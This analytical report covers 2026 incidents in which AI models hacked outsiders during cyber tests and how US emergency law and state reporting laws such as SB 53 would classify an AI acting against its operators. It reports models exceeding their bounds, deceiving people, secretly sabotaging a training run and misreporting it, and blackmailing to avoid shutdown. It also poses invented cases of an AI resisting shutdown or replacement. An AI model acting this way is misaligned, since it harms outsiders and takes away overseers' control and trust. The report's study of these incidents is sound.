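Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, tests their hacking skills with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model gets a fictional story, a target machine and a secret to retrieve from it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in exercises built by one outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is standard in these tests.

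In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to the public repository that most Python users install software from. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that check new packages by installing them in isolation. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into that firm's live database. The repository removed the package within an hour.

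Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with a similar name. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model was targeting a machine that the exercise automatically shut down. The model searched for the machine, concluded that the neighboring computers belonged to other contestants, and broke into them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, couldn't, and then broke into outside systems.

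In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. By September, it had changed its view and cited "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident separately, the copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled about 1 percent of the results as signs of a real system.

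All four incidents harmed outsiders, but they are weak evidence of disobedience because none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, although most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had little chance to do this kind of harm in them.

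### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026, but it had connected the models to the internet on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

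In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Mythos 5 also removed evidence and gave a false explanation when challenged. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

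Again, the model did not clearly break an instruction. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that UK AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet. The exercise had a list of forbidden targets that did not include the maintainer, but no such list could name every uninvolved person.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so UK AISI tested whether correcting this would have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes offline replays of the incident. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay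 with all 16. Yet when the researchers paused the task to question it, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

The researchers called this "motivated reasoning". They collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the computer's clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. Anthropic's own diagnosis was harsher about the model's conduct toward other people. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarizes that diagnosis as severe overreach and dishonesty.

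### Meta, Google, OpenAI and a case outside testing

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another organization during testing (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). Meta said the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). It blamed an error by its evaluation partner, which had given the model internet access (Moon, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, 2026). In September, it became public that a Google model had gained unauthorized access to three outside systems, a case that Järviniemi and colleagues group with the others. Both cases harmed outsiders, but neither company's admission suggests that the model was working against the company.

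In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The Claude and Meta models used a connection that somebody had left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models got past a barrier meant to contain them. That is closer to disregarding an instruction, even if nobody had stated one.

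In at least one incident outside testing, an AI agent offered code to a widely used programming library, and the volunteer who maintained the library rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer, again an outsider, to force a change of mind. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) treats the incident as a real-world warning sign.

### What models do with explicit limits

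Nobody interrupted the models during Anthropic's incidents, so Anthropic ran a test to see whether a model would have stopped on request. It replayed the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a user message that ruled out every system not named in the task. When the message came right before the model's next step, the model stopped 90 percent of the time. With one step in between, it stopped 55 percent of the time, and with three steps, 40 percent. Without the message, it never stopped. The model seems to have obeyed the new instruction at first and then gone back to what it had been doing. The researchers saw the same pattern in the two other incidents they studied closely.

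Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the edited summary, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. This is weaker evidence of disobedience than it sounds, because the warning was in a summary of the model's own work and not in a message from its operators. It is still a bad result, because a person who found such a warning in their own notes would at least stop and ask.

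The same team ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a specified target, and recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to anyone other than that target.

| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
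| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it predicted that an attack would fail. A more capable model with the same tendency might go ahead.

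The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their behavior, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra's rate may be misleading in the opposite direction, because in 89 percent of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might have acted differently on the real internet. The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's own simulation of its incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

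### Experiments with a simulated employer

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", in which a model pursues its own motivation against its user's instructions. The researchers tested models from several companies in fictional scenarios, and some of the models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing such behavior in the original blackmail tests.

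Their 2026 follow-up has the clearest example of an AI system working against its operators. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro plays the main research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The team plans a training run to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. In the backstory, Gemini has objected twice, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted its posting rights.

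In the run that the researchers describe in detail, Gemini reasoned that canceling the training job would alert the team, who would probably restart it. Instead, it secretly arranged for the job to change nothing, then reported that the training had succeeded. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly what the job had used.

Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11 of them. Eleven other models went through the same scenario 20 times each, and only Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention, which it did once. All eleven intervened openly in 2 to 13 of their runs. They placed a hold on the job or altered files, and they told the team. An open intervention still overrides the operators, but they know about it and can reverse it.

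These rates are weak evidence of how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario to produce them, working mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one Claude model. The sample of 20 runs is also small. A model that sabotaged one run in ten on average would show no sabotage in 20 runs about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the scenario might be a test, although it hid its interventions about as often when it didn't write this.

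In a second scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In one run, the model found evidence of the fraud and sent it to the lawyer handling the closure. Marcus told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors while he was away. The model disregarded an instruction and worked against its operator, though many people would think it did the right thing. In other runs, it helped Marcus cover up the payment.

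Other tests have found little or no sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. Two Claude models often refused to do the work, but did so openly. In a later round, UK AISI started models partway through an act of sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 percent, Opus 4.6 3 percent, and Opus 4.7 never. UK AISI advised caution about these results because its methods are still in development, the tests cover only some kinds of misbehavior, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

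### Targets, obstacles and concealment

In most real incidents that have a detailed public account, the system chose its own victims. Mythos 5 found the maintainer in the British case by searching for software projects that matched the theme of its exercise. The internal research model picked the computers next to its missing target. Opus 4.7 is a partial exception because it attacked a company whose name resembled the one in its instructions.

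The systems also adjusted when something blocked them. Anthropic's account of the Mythos 5 incident covers 1,881 actions. The model settled on its plan around the 70th action and published the malicious package around the 1,400th. It spent most of the time in between trying to register an account, switching methods each time one failed. After the repository removed the package, the model was preparing another when the session timed out. Dams do not adapt in this way, and insects develop resistance through generations of selection, whereas the model worked out its next move within hours.

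Concealment is less consistent across these cases. In the four Anthropic incidents, the models did not try to hide anything from the people running the test. In the British case, Mythos 5 deceived outsiders with fake identities and a false explanation. Models clearly hid their conduct from their operators only in simulations. One of Anthropic's follow-up experiments is a less clear case. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm, it admitted the possibility 13 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent when they described its answer as a private note.

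The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognized the name of a real company, but it did so in only 5.5 percent of replays from that point. When the researchers gave it a way to abandon the task without penalty, it always did so within a few steps of losing its target. This suggests that the model had a strong tendency to finish its assignment but no particular goal of attacking anyone.

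### How far this amounts to intent

"Intent" could mean at least three things, and the evidence differs for each. The first is planning. Mythos 5 chose a goal, worked out the steps and followed them for more than a thousand actions, which easily fits the "planned course of action" in DHS's definition of an intentional hazard.

Intent could also require knowing that the victims were real. Opus 4.7 would meet that condition, because its written reasoning identified them as real. For Mythos 5 the evidence is mixed. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88 percent of answers that its actions might affect real systems, but that share fell to almost zero as the task went on. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to mention the possibility but did not change what it did. When a line in its results stated that it had reached a live machine on the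 public internet, it always gave up its original route, but in 22 percent of replays it went looking for a simulated one. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and these sometimes indicated "real" while the model was writing "simulated". The company considers those results inconclusive.

The most demanding sense of intent is wanting the harm itself, or wanting to defeat the operators. Nothing in the published accounts of the real incidents shows this. The harm was a side effect of trying to finish an exercise, which makes these models more like a company that dumps waste in a river to save money than like a terrorist. Gemini's sabotage comes much closer. Gemini wrote that it should "intervene subtly", and it later told the project lead that it had hidden its actions to avoid detection. Most people would readily call the sabotage intentional if an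 employee had written the same things.

But the project and the project lead were fictional, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behavior. Anthropic's July account relied on Claude's own statements about the simulation. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on those statements alone. The same caution applies to a written confession.

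## What the category decides in law, funding and response

An invented case illustrates the consequences of the label. A regional power company uses an AI system to balance supply and demand on its grid. In January, the engineers order it to shut down for repairs. The system revokes their access and keeps running the grid, and its decisions leave 400,000 customers without power for three days. Businesses lose $600 million, but nobody is hurt, and there is no fire, flood or explosion.

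Officials could classify this blackout as either technological or human-caused. Their choice would have almost no effect on the federal disaster aid available, but it would somewhat affect which agencies took charge. The state laws that deal directly with AI incidents use neither label.

### Disaster aid under the Stafford Act

The president can make federal aid available by declaring either a major disaster or an emergency. FEMA's *Stafford Act*, a page from a training course, defines a major disaster as any natural catastrophe, such as a hurricane or a drought, or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion", if the president finds the damage severe enough. It defines an emergency as any occasion when the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or public health, or avert a catastrophe.

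The words "regardless of cause" mean that a flood can be a major disaster whether a storm broke the dam, the owner neglected it or someone deliberately blew it up. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 was declared a major disaster on the same basis, because it was an explosion.

The blackout doesn't fit either half of the definition, because it wasn't natural and involved no fire, flood or explosion. Lawyers have some room to argue about the first half, because the act introduces its examples of natural catastrophes with "including", which leaves the list open. The Congressional Research Service's *Would an Influenza Pandemic Qualify as a Major Disaster* considers a similar question, since the act doesn't mention disease. In 2020 President Trump settled that question in practice by declaring major disasters for COVID-19 in every state. But the second half of the definition covers only fires,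 floods and explosions, so there is no similar argument for a blackout caused by a computer.

The closest precedent is probably the contaminated water in Flint, Michigan. In January 2016 the governor asked for a major disaster declaration because lead had leached into the city's supply. The Obama administration refused because the contamination was man-made and was not a fire, flood or explosion. It declared an emergency instead.

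The president could declare an emergency for the blackout too. Federal agencies could then send generators, food, water and medicine, and help run shelters. The federal government would pay at least 75 percent of eligible costs. The act limits this aid to $5 million per emergency, but the president can exceed the limit if lives or property are still in danger and no other help will arrive in time.

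FEMA describes emergency aid as "more limited" than aid for a major disaster. A major disaster declaration can also pay for permanent repairs to public buildings, unemployment benefits for people the disaster put out of work, and crisis counseling. Neither kind of declaration would repay the $600 million, because the Stafford Act doesn't compensate businesses for lost sales.

If the system had instead opened the gates of a dam and flooded a town, the president could have declared a major disaster, whatever anyone thought about the system's intentions. A transformer explosion might not have been enough, because the explosion itself has to cause the severe damage.

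Who has to ask for help also varies. FEMA explains on another page of the course that the president can declare a major disaster only after a governor or tribal chief executive certifies that the state or tribal government and the affected local governments are overwhelmed. The president can sometimes declare an emergency without a request, mainly when the federal government has primary responsibility for the response. A privately owned grid does not obviously meet that condition, so in this case the governor would probably have to ask. Evidence that a foreign government had tampered with the system might change that, which is one of the few ways the cause could matter here.

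### Prevention and terrorism grants

The prevention mission area covers only terrorism, so it excludes accidents and also ordinary crime, even though crime is human-caused. The Homeland Security Act defines terrorism partly by its apparent purpose, which is to intimidate or coerce a population or to influence a government. An AI system that locks out engineers so that it can finish its task has no such purpose, so efforts to stop it would fall under protection or mitigation.

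This gap is smaller than it sounds, because protection and prevention share several capabilities, including interdiction and disruption. The limit matters more for funding, because the main homeland security grants to states and large urban areas must support preparedness for terrorism. Recipients may buy things that also help with other hazards, so a county can buy radios for a bomb attack and use them in a flood. A county that wanted to train its staff for an AI system that resists shutdown would have to show that the training also helped against terrorists. It could probably do this by describing the exercise as a cyber attack.

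### Who takes charge

Under a directive that President Bush issued in 2003, the Secretary of Homeland Security coordinates the federal response to major incidents of all kinds. Other agencies lead particular tasks, which depend on the cause of the incident.

| Event | Who leads for the federal government |
|---|---|
| Chemical or oil spill | The Environmental Protection Agency inland, and the Coast Guard in coastal areas |
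| Terrorist attack | The FBI for the criminal investigation, with FEMA coordinating help for the affected community |
| Cyber incident | The FBI for the investigation, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for helping the victim |

For a power failure, the Department of Energy coordinates federal help with restoring supply, though the utilities do the repairs.

The division of work for cyber incidents comes from President Obama's 2016 directive. Its definition of a cyber incident covers events on a computer network that endanger computers, information or infrastructure, and it doesn't mention an attacker. It is wider than the rule in the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which counted only events that a person caused intentionally. The blackout would be a cyber incident under the directive even if everyone agreed it was an accident.

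CISA's half of the work would suit the case well, because the company would need help getting back into its own computers. The FBI's half would fit less well, because its agents normally try to identify the culprit and disrupt the culprit's next actions, and here they would trace the incident to software the victim had installed. They could still look for negligence by the company or the developer, or for an outsider who had tampered with the system.

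The two halves can also conflict. Investigators want to preserve a compromised computer as evidence, while engineers want to wipe it and restore service. If an AI system is still active, the engineers have the stronger case, because delay gives the system more time to react.

These arrangements may change because the White House's March 2025 order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, put the 2003 directive under review along with Presidential Policy Directive 8.

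### What California requires developers to report

California has gone further than the federal government in addressing AI incidents by name. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025 and in effect since 2026, requires reports of "critical safety incidents" to go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's counterpart to FEMA.

The law applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

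- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- A loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. An evaluation designed to bring out this behavior doesn't count.

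A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

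The developer of the power company's system would probably not have to report the blackout, because the losses are below $1 billion and a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury. If a customer had broken an arm on unlit stairs, the developer might have had to report it, although it could dispute whether the loss of control caused the fall.

The rule on deception wouldn't apply either, because it covers a model that deceives its developer, and this one worked against the power company, which used the model but didn't develop it. The rule leaves out users even though the definition of catastrophic risk mentions evading a user's control. The power company has no duty to report, but it could presumably use the channel that SB 53 opens to members of the public.

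SB 53's wording could place loss of control in either of two FEMA categories, technological or human-caused. In its findings, the legislature refers to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The first two are malicious uses, so loss of control is presumably the malfunction, which would make it technological. But the operative definitions describe a model that deceives, evades and commits what would otherwise be crimes, which is how one would describe an adversary and so fits the human-caused category.

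SB 53's comparison with human crime partly avoids the problem of intent. Nobody has to prove that a model can intend anything, only that the same conduct by a person would be a crime. But murder and theft depend on the person's state of mind, and the law doesn't specify what state of mind to assume for the hypothetical person. For example, a person who cut off the power to a hospital might be a murderer or merely careless. This difficulty doesn't arise for cyberattacks, because SB 53 lists them separately, without the comparison.

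A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, none of which requires the developer to classify the cause.

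The reports go to a cybersecurity office. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal for them, and a California State Assembly bill analysis describes the center as the hub of the state government's cybersecurity work. A developer would use the same portal to report a model that had helped someone make a biological weapon. The choice is sensible, because the center's staff understand computers better than flood planners do. It also means the first people to read about a loss of control are likely to think of it as a kind of cyber attack.

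Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These assessments must cover the risk that a model will get around oversight. The summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report of anonymized and combined information about the incidents.

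### SB 53 and the Hugging Face break-in

The law was first seriously tested in its first year, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

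Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm of a sort that didn't happen here. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) therefore focus on the fourth, deception of the developer, and break it into three conditions.

The first is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought this uncertain in July, because the models might have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence came in late August, after Snow had testified. The research organization METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a good deal like deception.

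The second condition is that the incident happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior. This condition is arguably met, because OpenAI was evaluating the models' hacking skill inside a closed environment, not whether they would attack a real company.

The third condition is the hardest to establish. The incident has to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, but nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, which makes it difficult to decide when an increase in risk is material.

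They think the law has the order of events backwards. Under SB 53, a developer has to report an incident only after establishing that it involved deception and showed a greater risk, but a government needs the report to find out whether either is true. They would require reports of serious events such as loss of control even when no harm results, and of events that are unexpected or reveal a security failure. Their objection seems right for this kind of hazard. A dam owner can learn from a small leak, and a report of an AI system's early escape is useful to officials mainly because the escape hasn't yet hurt anyone.

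Cal OES reads SB 53 more narrowly. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, since an office that received every such report could miss the important ones. But in this case AI systems had broken out of their developer's confinement, and the state learned about it because OpenAI chose to publish it.

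The similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The state's attorney general announced an investigation into the OpenAI incident.

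Governor Newsom of California responded on September 18 with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its preamble cites both attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI and AI agents that worked "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat their developers' security. It puts the two in the same sentence and treats them as equally good reasons to act. The order assigns the work to the Government Operations Agency rather than Cal OES. According to the local news report *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026), the order could lead to a required emergency "kill switch", which a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have mandated.

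In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) still regard the law as a critical first step because it produces evidence for later policy. They also conclude that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three states define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena, so probably none of their laws would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The states differ on who receives the reports and how soon.

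| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management and homeland security agency, and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| In force | 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

Governor Kathy Hochul approved a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and signed the final one on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act creates an office to administer it within the department that regulates banks and insurers. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* calls the office "as-yet-unnamed". New York has thus assigned AI incidents to a business regulator, which can write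 rules and is used to examining companies but doesn't run shelters or send out search teams.

Illinois's frontier AI safety law puts the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in charge, in consultation with the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) reports that developers will also send the agency regular summaries of their internal risk assessments.

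An emergency management agency can combine these reports with what it knows about local power plants and hospitals, but it may have nobody who can judge whether a developer's account is believable. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead when an incident threatens national security, and they criticize state laws that restrict the sharing of developers' internal assessments. In California, Cal OES may pass incident reports to the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't extend that permission to the quarterly summaries.

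SB 53 also lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's. As of September 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law.

### AI in federal risk assessment

Congress has dealt with accidental and deliberate AI risks together at least once. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which it passed as part of a defense bill, required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA administrator to assess the risks that could do the most harm to humanity over the next 30 years. The act's examples include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies.

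RAND carried out the assessment for DHS and published it in 2024. It covers six threats: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war and rapid climate change. Because AI has its own entry, AI accidents are included, whereas the Strategic National Risk Assessment left out accidental computer failures. But the entry covers both terrorists who use AI to design a germ and a system that nobody can shut down, and these risks need different precautions.

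RAND researchers followed this in 2025 with a report on emergency preparedness for a loss of control. It covers how to detect such an incident, alert people with the authority to act, and contain it. A government could do all this without deciding whether the incident was technological or human-caused.

Someone would have to decide whether an AI system acting against its operators belongs in the National Risk Register, because the White House's March 2025 order limits the register to "natural and malign risks". The order's examples are cyber attacks, wildfires, hurricanes and space weather, and include no accidents. The register's figures are meant to inform the intelligence agencies, federal budget priorities, and investment by states and private companies, so a risk left out of it could lose funding and attention.

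Other official documents from 2026 use broader language. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) counts accidents and aging equipment among the risks to infrastructure. The White House's *Presidential Message on National Preparedness Month* (2026), issued in September, urged Americans to prepare for "natural and man-made threats", which could cover both a chemical leak and an AI system acting against its operators. The omission in the order may therefore be loose drafting, but people compiling a register would still have to start from the order's wording.

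The order also called for a national resilience strategy within 90 days, and the president issued the strategy on June 23, 2026, about a year late. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) describes the register as still to be implemented. It says the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility" and calls on officials to base their figures on realistic assessments, not on "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". The strategy presents AI as a technology to build and use, not as a source of risk.

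The instruction to be realistic could exclude an AI system that acts against its operators, because no such system has yet caused a disaster. But the 2011 assessment included a terrorist nuclear attack, which a strict reader might have excluded on the same grounds. The break-ins of summer 2026 make the AI case harder to dismiss as speculation, but they don't provide the frequency and damage figures that a quantified register needs.

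Until the register appears, communities can use FEMA's National Risk Index, but only for natural hazards. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026) found that the index doesn't help emergency managers apply its information, and that FEMA doesn't ask users whether it is useful.

The index would not cover the January blackout. The register could include it only as a malign risk, and whether it qualified would depend on what "malign" means. If the word describes a motive, officials would have to attribute a motive to the AI system. If it describes a harmful effect, the blackout would easily qualify, but so would a dam that failed because nobody had repaired it.

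## The argument for classing such a system as a technological hazard

In the January blackout, an AI system decided to keep working, and customers lost power as a side effect. The technological category is harder to justify if the system causes outages on purpose, in the everyday sense, and then misreports them.

Suppose a regional power utility uses an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, to run part of its network and write the daily reports that managers rely on. The utility decides to replace the agent with a newer product, and the agent finds the plan in the company's files. Over the next two weeks it causes several outages in the districts due to switch first and blames them on the new product in its reports. Managers postpone the replacement. Nobody at the utility, the developer or anywhere else wanted the outages.

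There is no public record of such an event at a real utility, and the closest published case is probably Gemini's sabotage of a fictional training run. But if this event fits the technological category, most milder ones do too.

### The four premises

The argument for calling the outages technological runs as follows:

1. No person intended the harm.
2. An adversary has to be a person, a group, an organization or a government.
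3. Unintended harm from a human-made system is technological.
4. A system that turns on its operators has failed.

Therefore the outages are a technological hazard.

If only people can be adversaries and no person intended the harm, the outages can't be human-caused, and they aren't an act of nature. Ruling out those two categories doesn't prove that the outages are a technological hazard, because the three categories may not cover every event. The premises about unintended harm and failure are meant to show that the outages meet the definition of a technological hazard, which covers accidents and system failures.

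### How DHS and the International AI Safety Report sort AI risks

In December 2023 DHS's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a preliminary list that sorts AI risks to infrastructure along similar lines. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) reproduces it. "Attacks using AI" include cyber attacks that someone uses AI to plan or carry out. "Attacks targeting AI systems" include manipulating a system so that it harms the infrastructure it supports. "Failures in AI design and implementation" are deficiencies in how people plan, build or run an AI system that cause "malfunctions or unintended behavior".

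DHS used the same three categories in its April 2024 safety guidelines for critical infrastructure owners and operators, according to the cybersecurity research site SoS-VO. It used them again in November 2024 in a framework for AI in infrastructure, which the law blog Alston Privacy summarizes.

The utility's agent would fall under failures in design and implementation. Its behavior was harmful and unintended by its owners, and nobody had attacked the agent or used it to attack the grid. IBM's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* lists autonomy, brittleness and inscrutability as common failures in this category. Companies buy agents for their autonomy, but if IBM's summary is accurate, DHS was concerned about systems that act too independently as well as systems that break.

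This is a limited precedent, because DHS was sorting risks from AI and didn't say where design failures belong among FEMA's three categories. Federal agencies had also told DHS that infrastructure companies used AI mainly to support work that was already partly automated, and that more complex uses were still to come, so officials probably had in mind a bad forecast of electricity demand more than an agent that resists replacement.

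It is also unclear how much weight the guidelines still carry. DHS wrote them in response to an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, as Dobbe noted in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). DHS has since told GAO that agencies can't prepare new risk assessments for their sectors until the administration finishes the infrastructure policy review that the White House ordered in March 2025. As of July 2026, DHS expected to finish improving its instructions for those assessments by March 31, 2027. The yearly assessments that informed the April 2024 guidelines have stopped, though the guidelines themselves have not been withdrawn by any of these actions.

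The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the research on AI risks with guidance from more than 100 experts, is a more recent, international precedent. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs, and it puts loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. Its glossary defines a malfunction as the failure of a system "to operate as intended by its developer or user". The outages easily fit that definition, because neither the developer nor the utility intended them.

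The outages might not count as loss of control in the same report, however. Bengio and colleagues use the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and the utility could presumably go back to running its network by hand. The report's categories also seem to overlap, since the pages on loss of control discuss people who deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, perhaps out of malice, which sounds like malicious use. The report seems to keep the whole subject in one place instead of splitting it by cause.

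### "No person intended the harm"

The invented case assumes that no person intended the outages, but investigators of a real case would have to establish this. They would want to check that nobody at the agent's developer had encouraged the outages, since the developer would profit if the utility kept its product. An outsider might also have hijacked the agent. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a website or database that an agent reads, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. Bengio and colleagues describe these attacks as particularly difficult to defend against. If investigators found such an attack, the outages would be a human-caused incident.

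The agent's false reports would slow the investigation. But doubt about the cause doesn't weaken the argument, which concerns how to classify the event once people know that nobody was behind it. Officials face the same problem with an outbreak of food poisoning, and in both cases it is sensible to treat the category as provisional until the investigation ends.

### "An adversary has to be a person, a group, an organization or a government"

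DHS's definition of an adversary predates AI agents that could run a power network, so the fact that it doesn't mention them is weak evidence that DHS meant to exclude them. Other official wording is looser. Most of the attacks in the SNRA involve a "hostile non-state actor", and someone reading that phrase literally could argue that the agent is hostile, isn't a state and takes actions.

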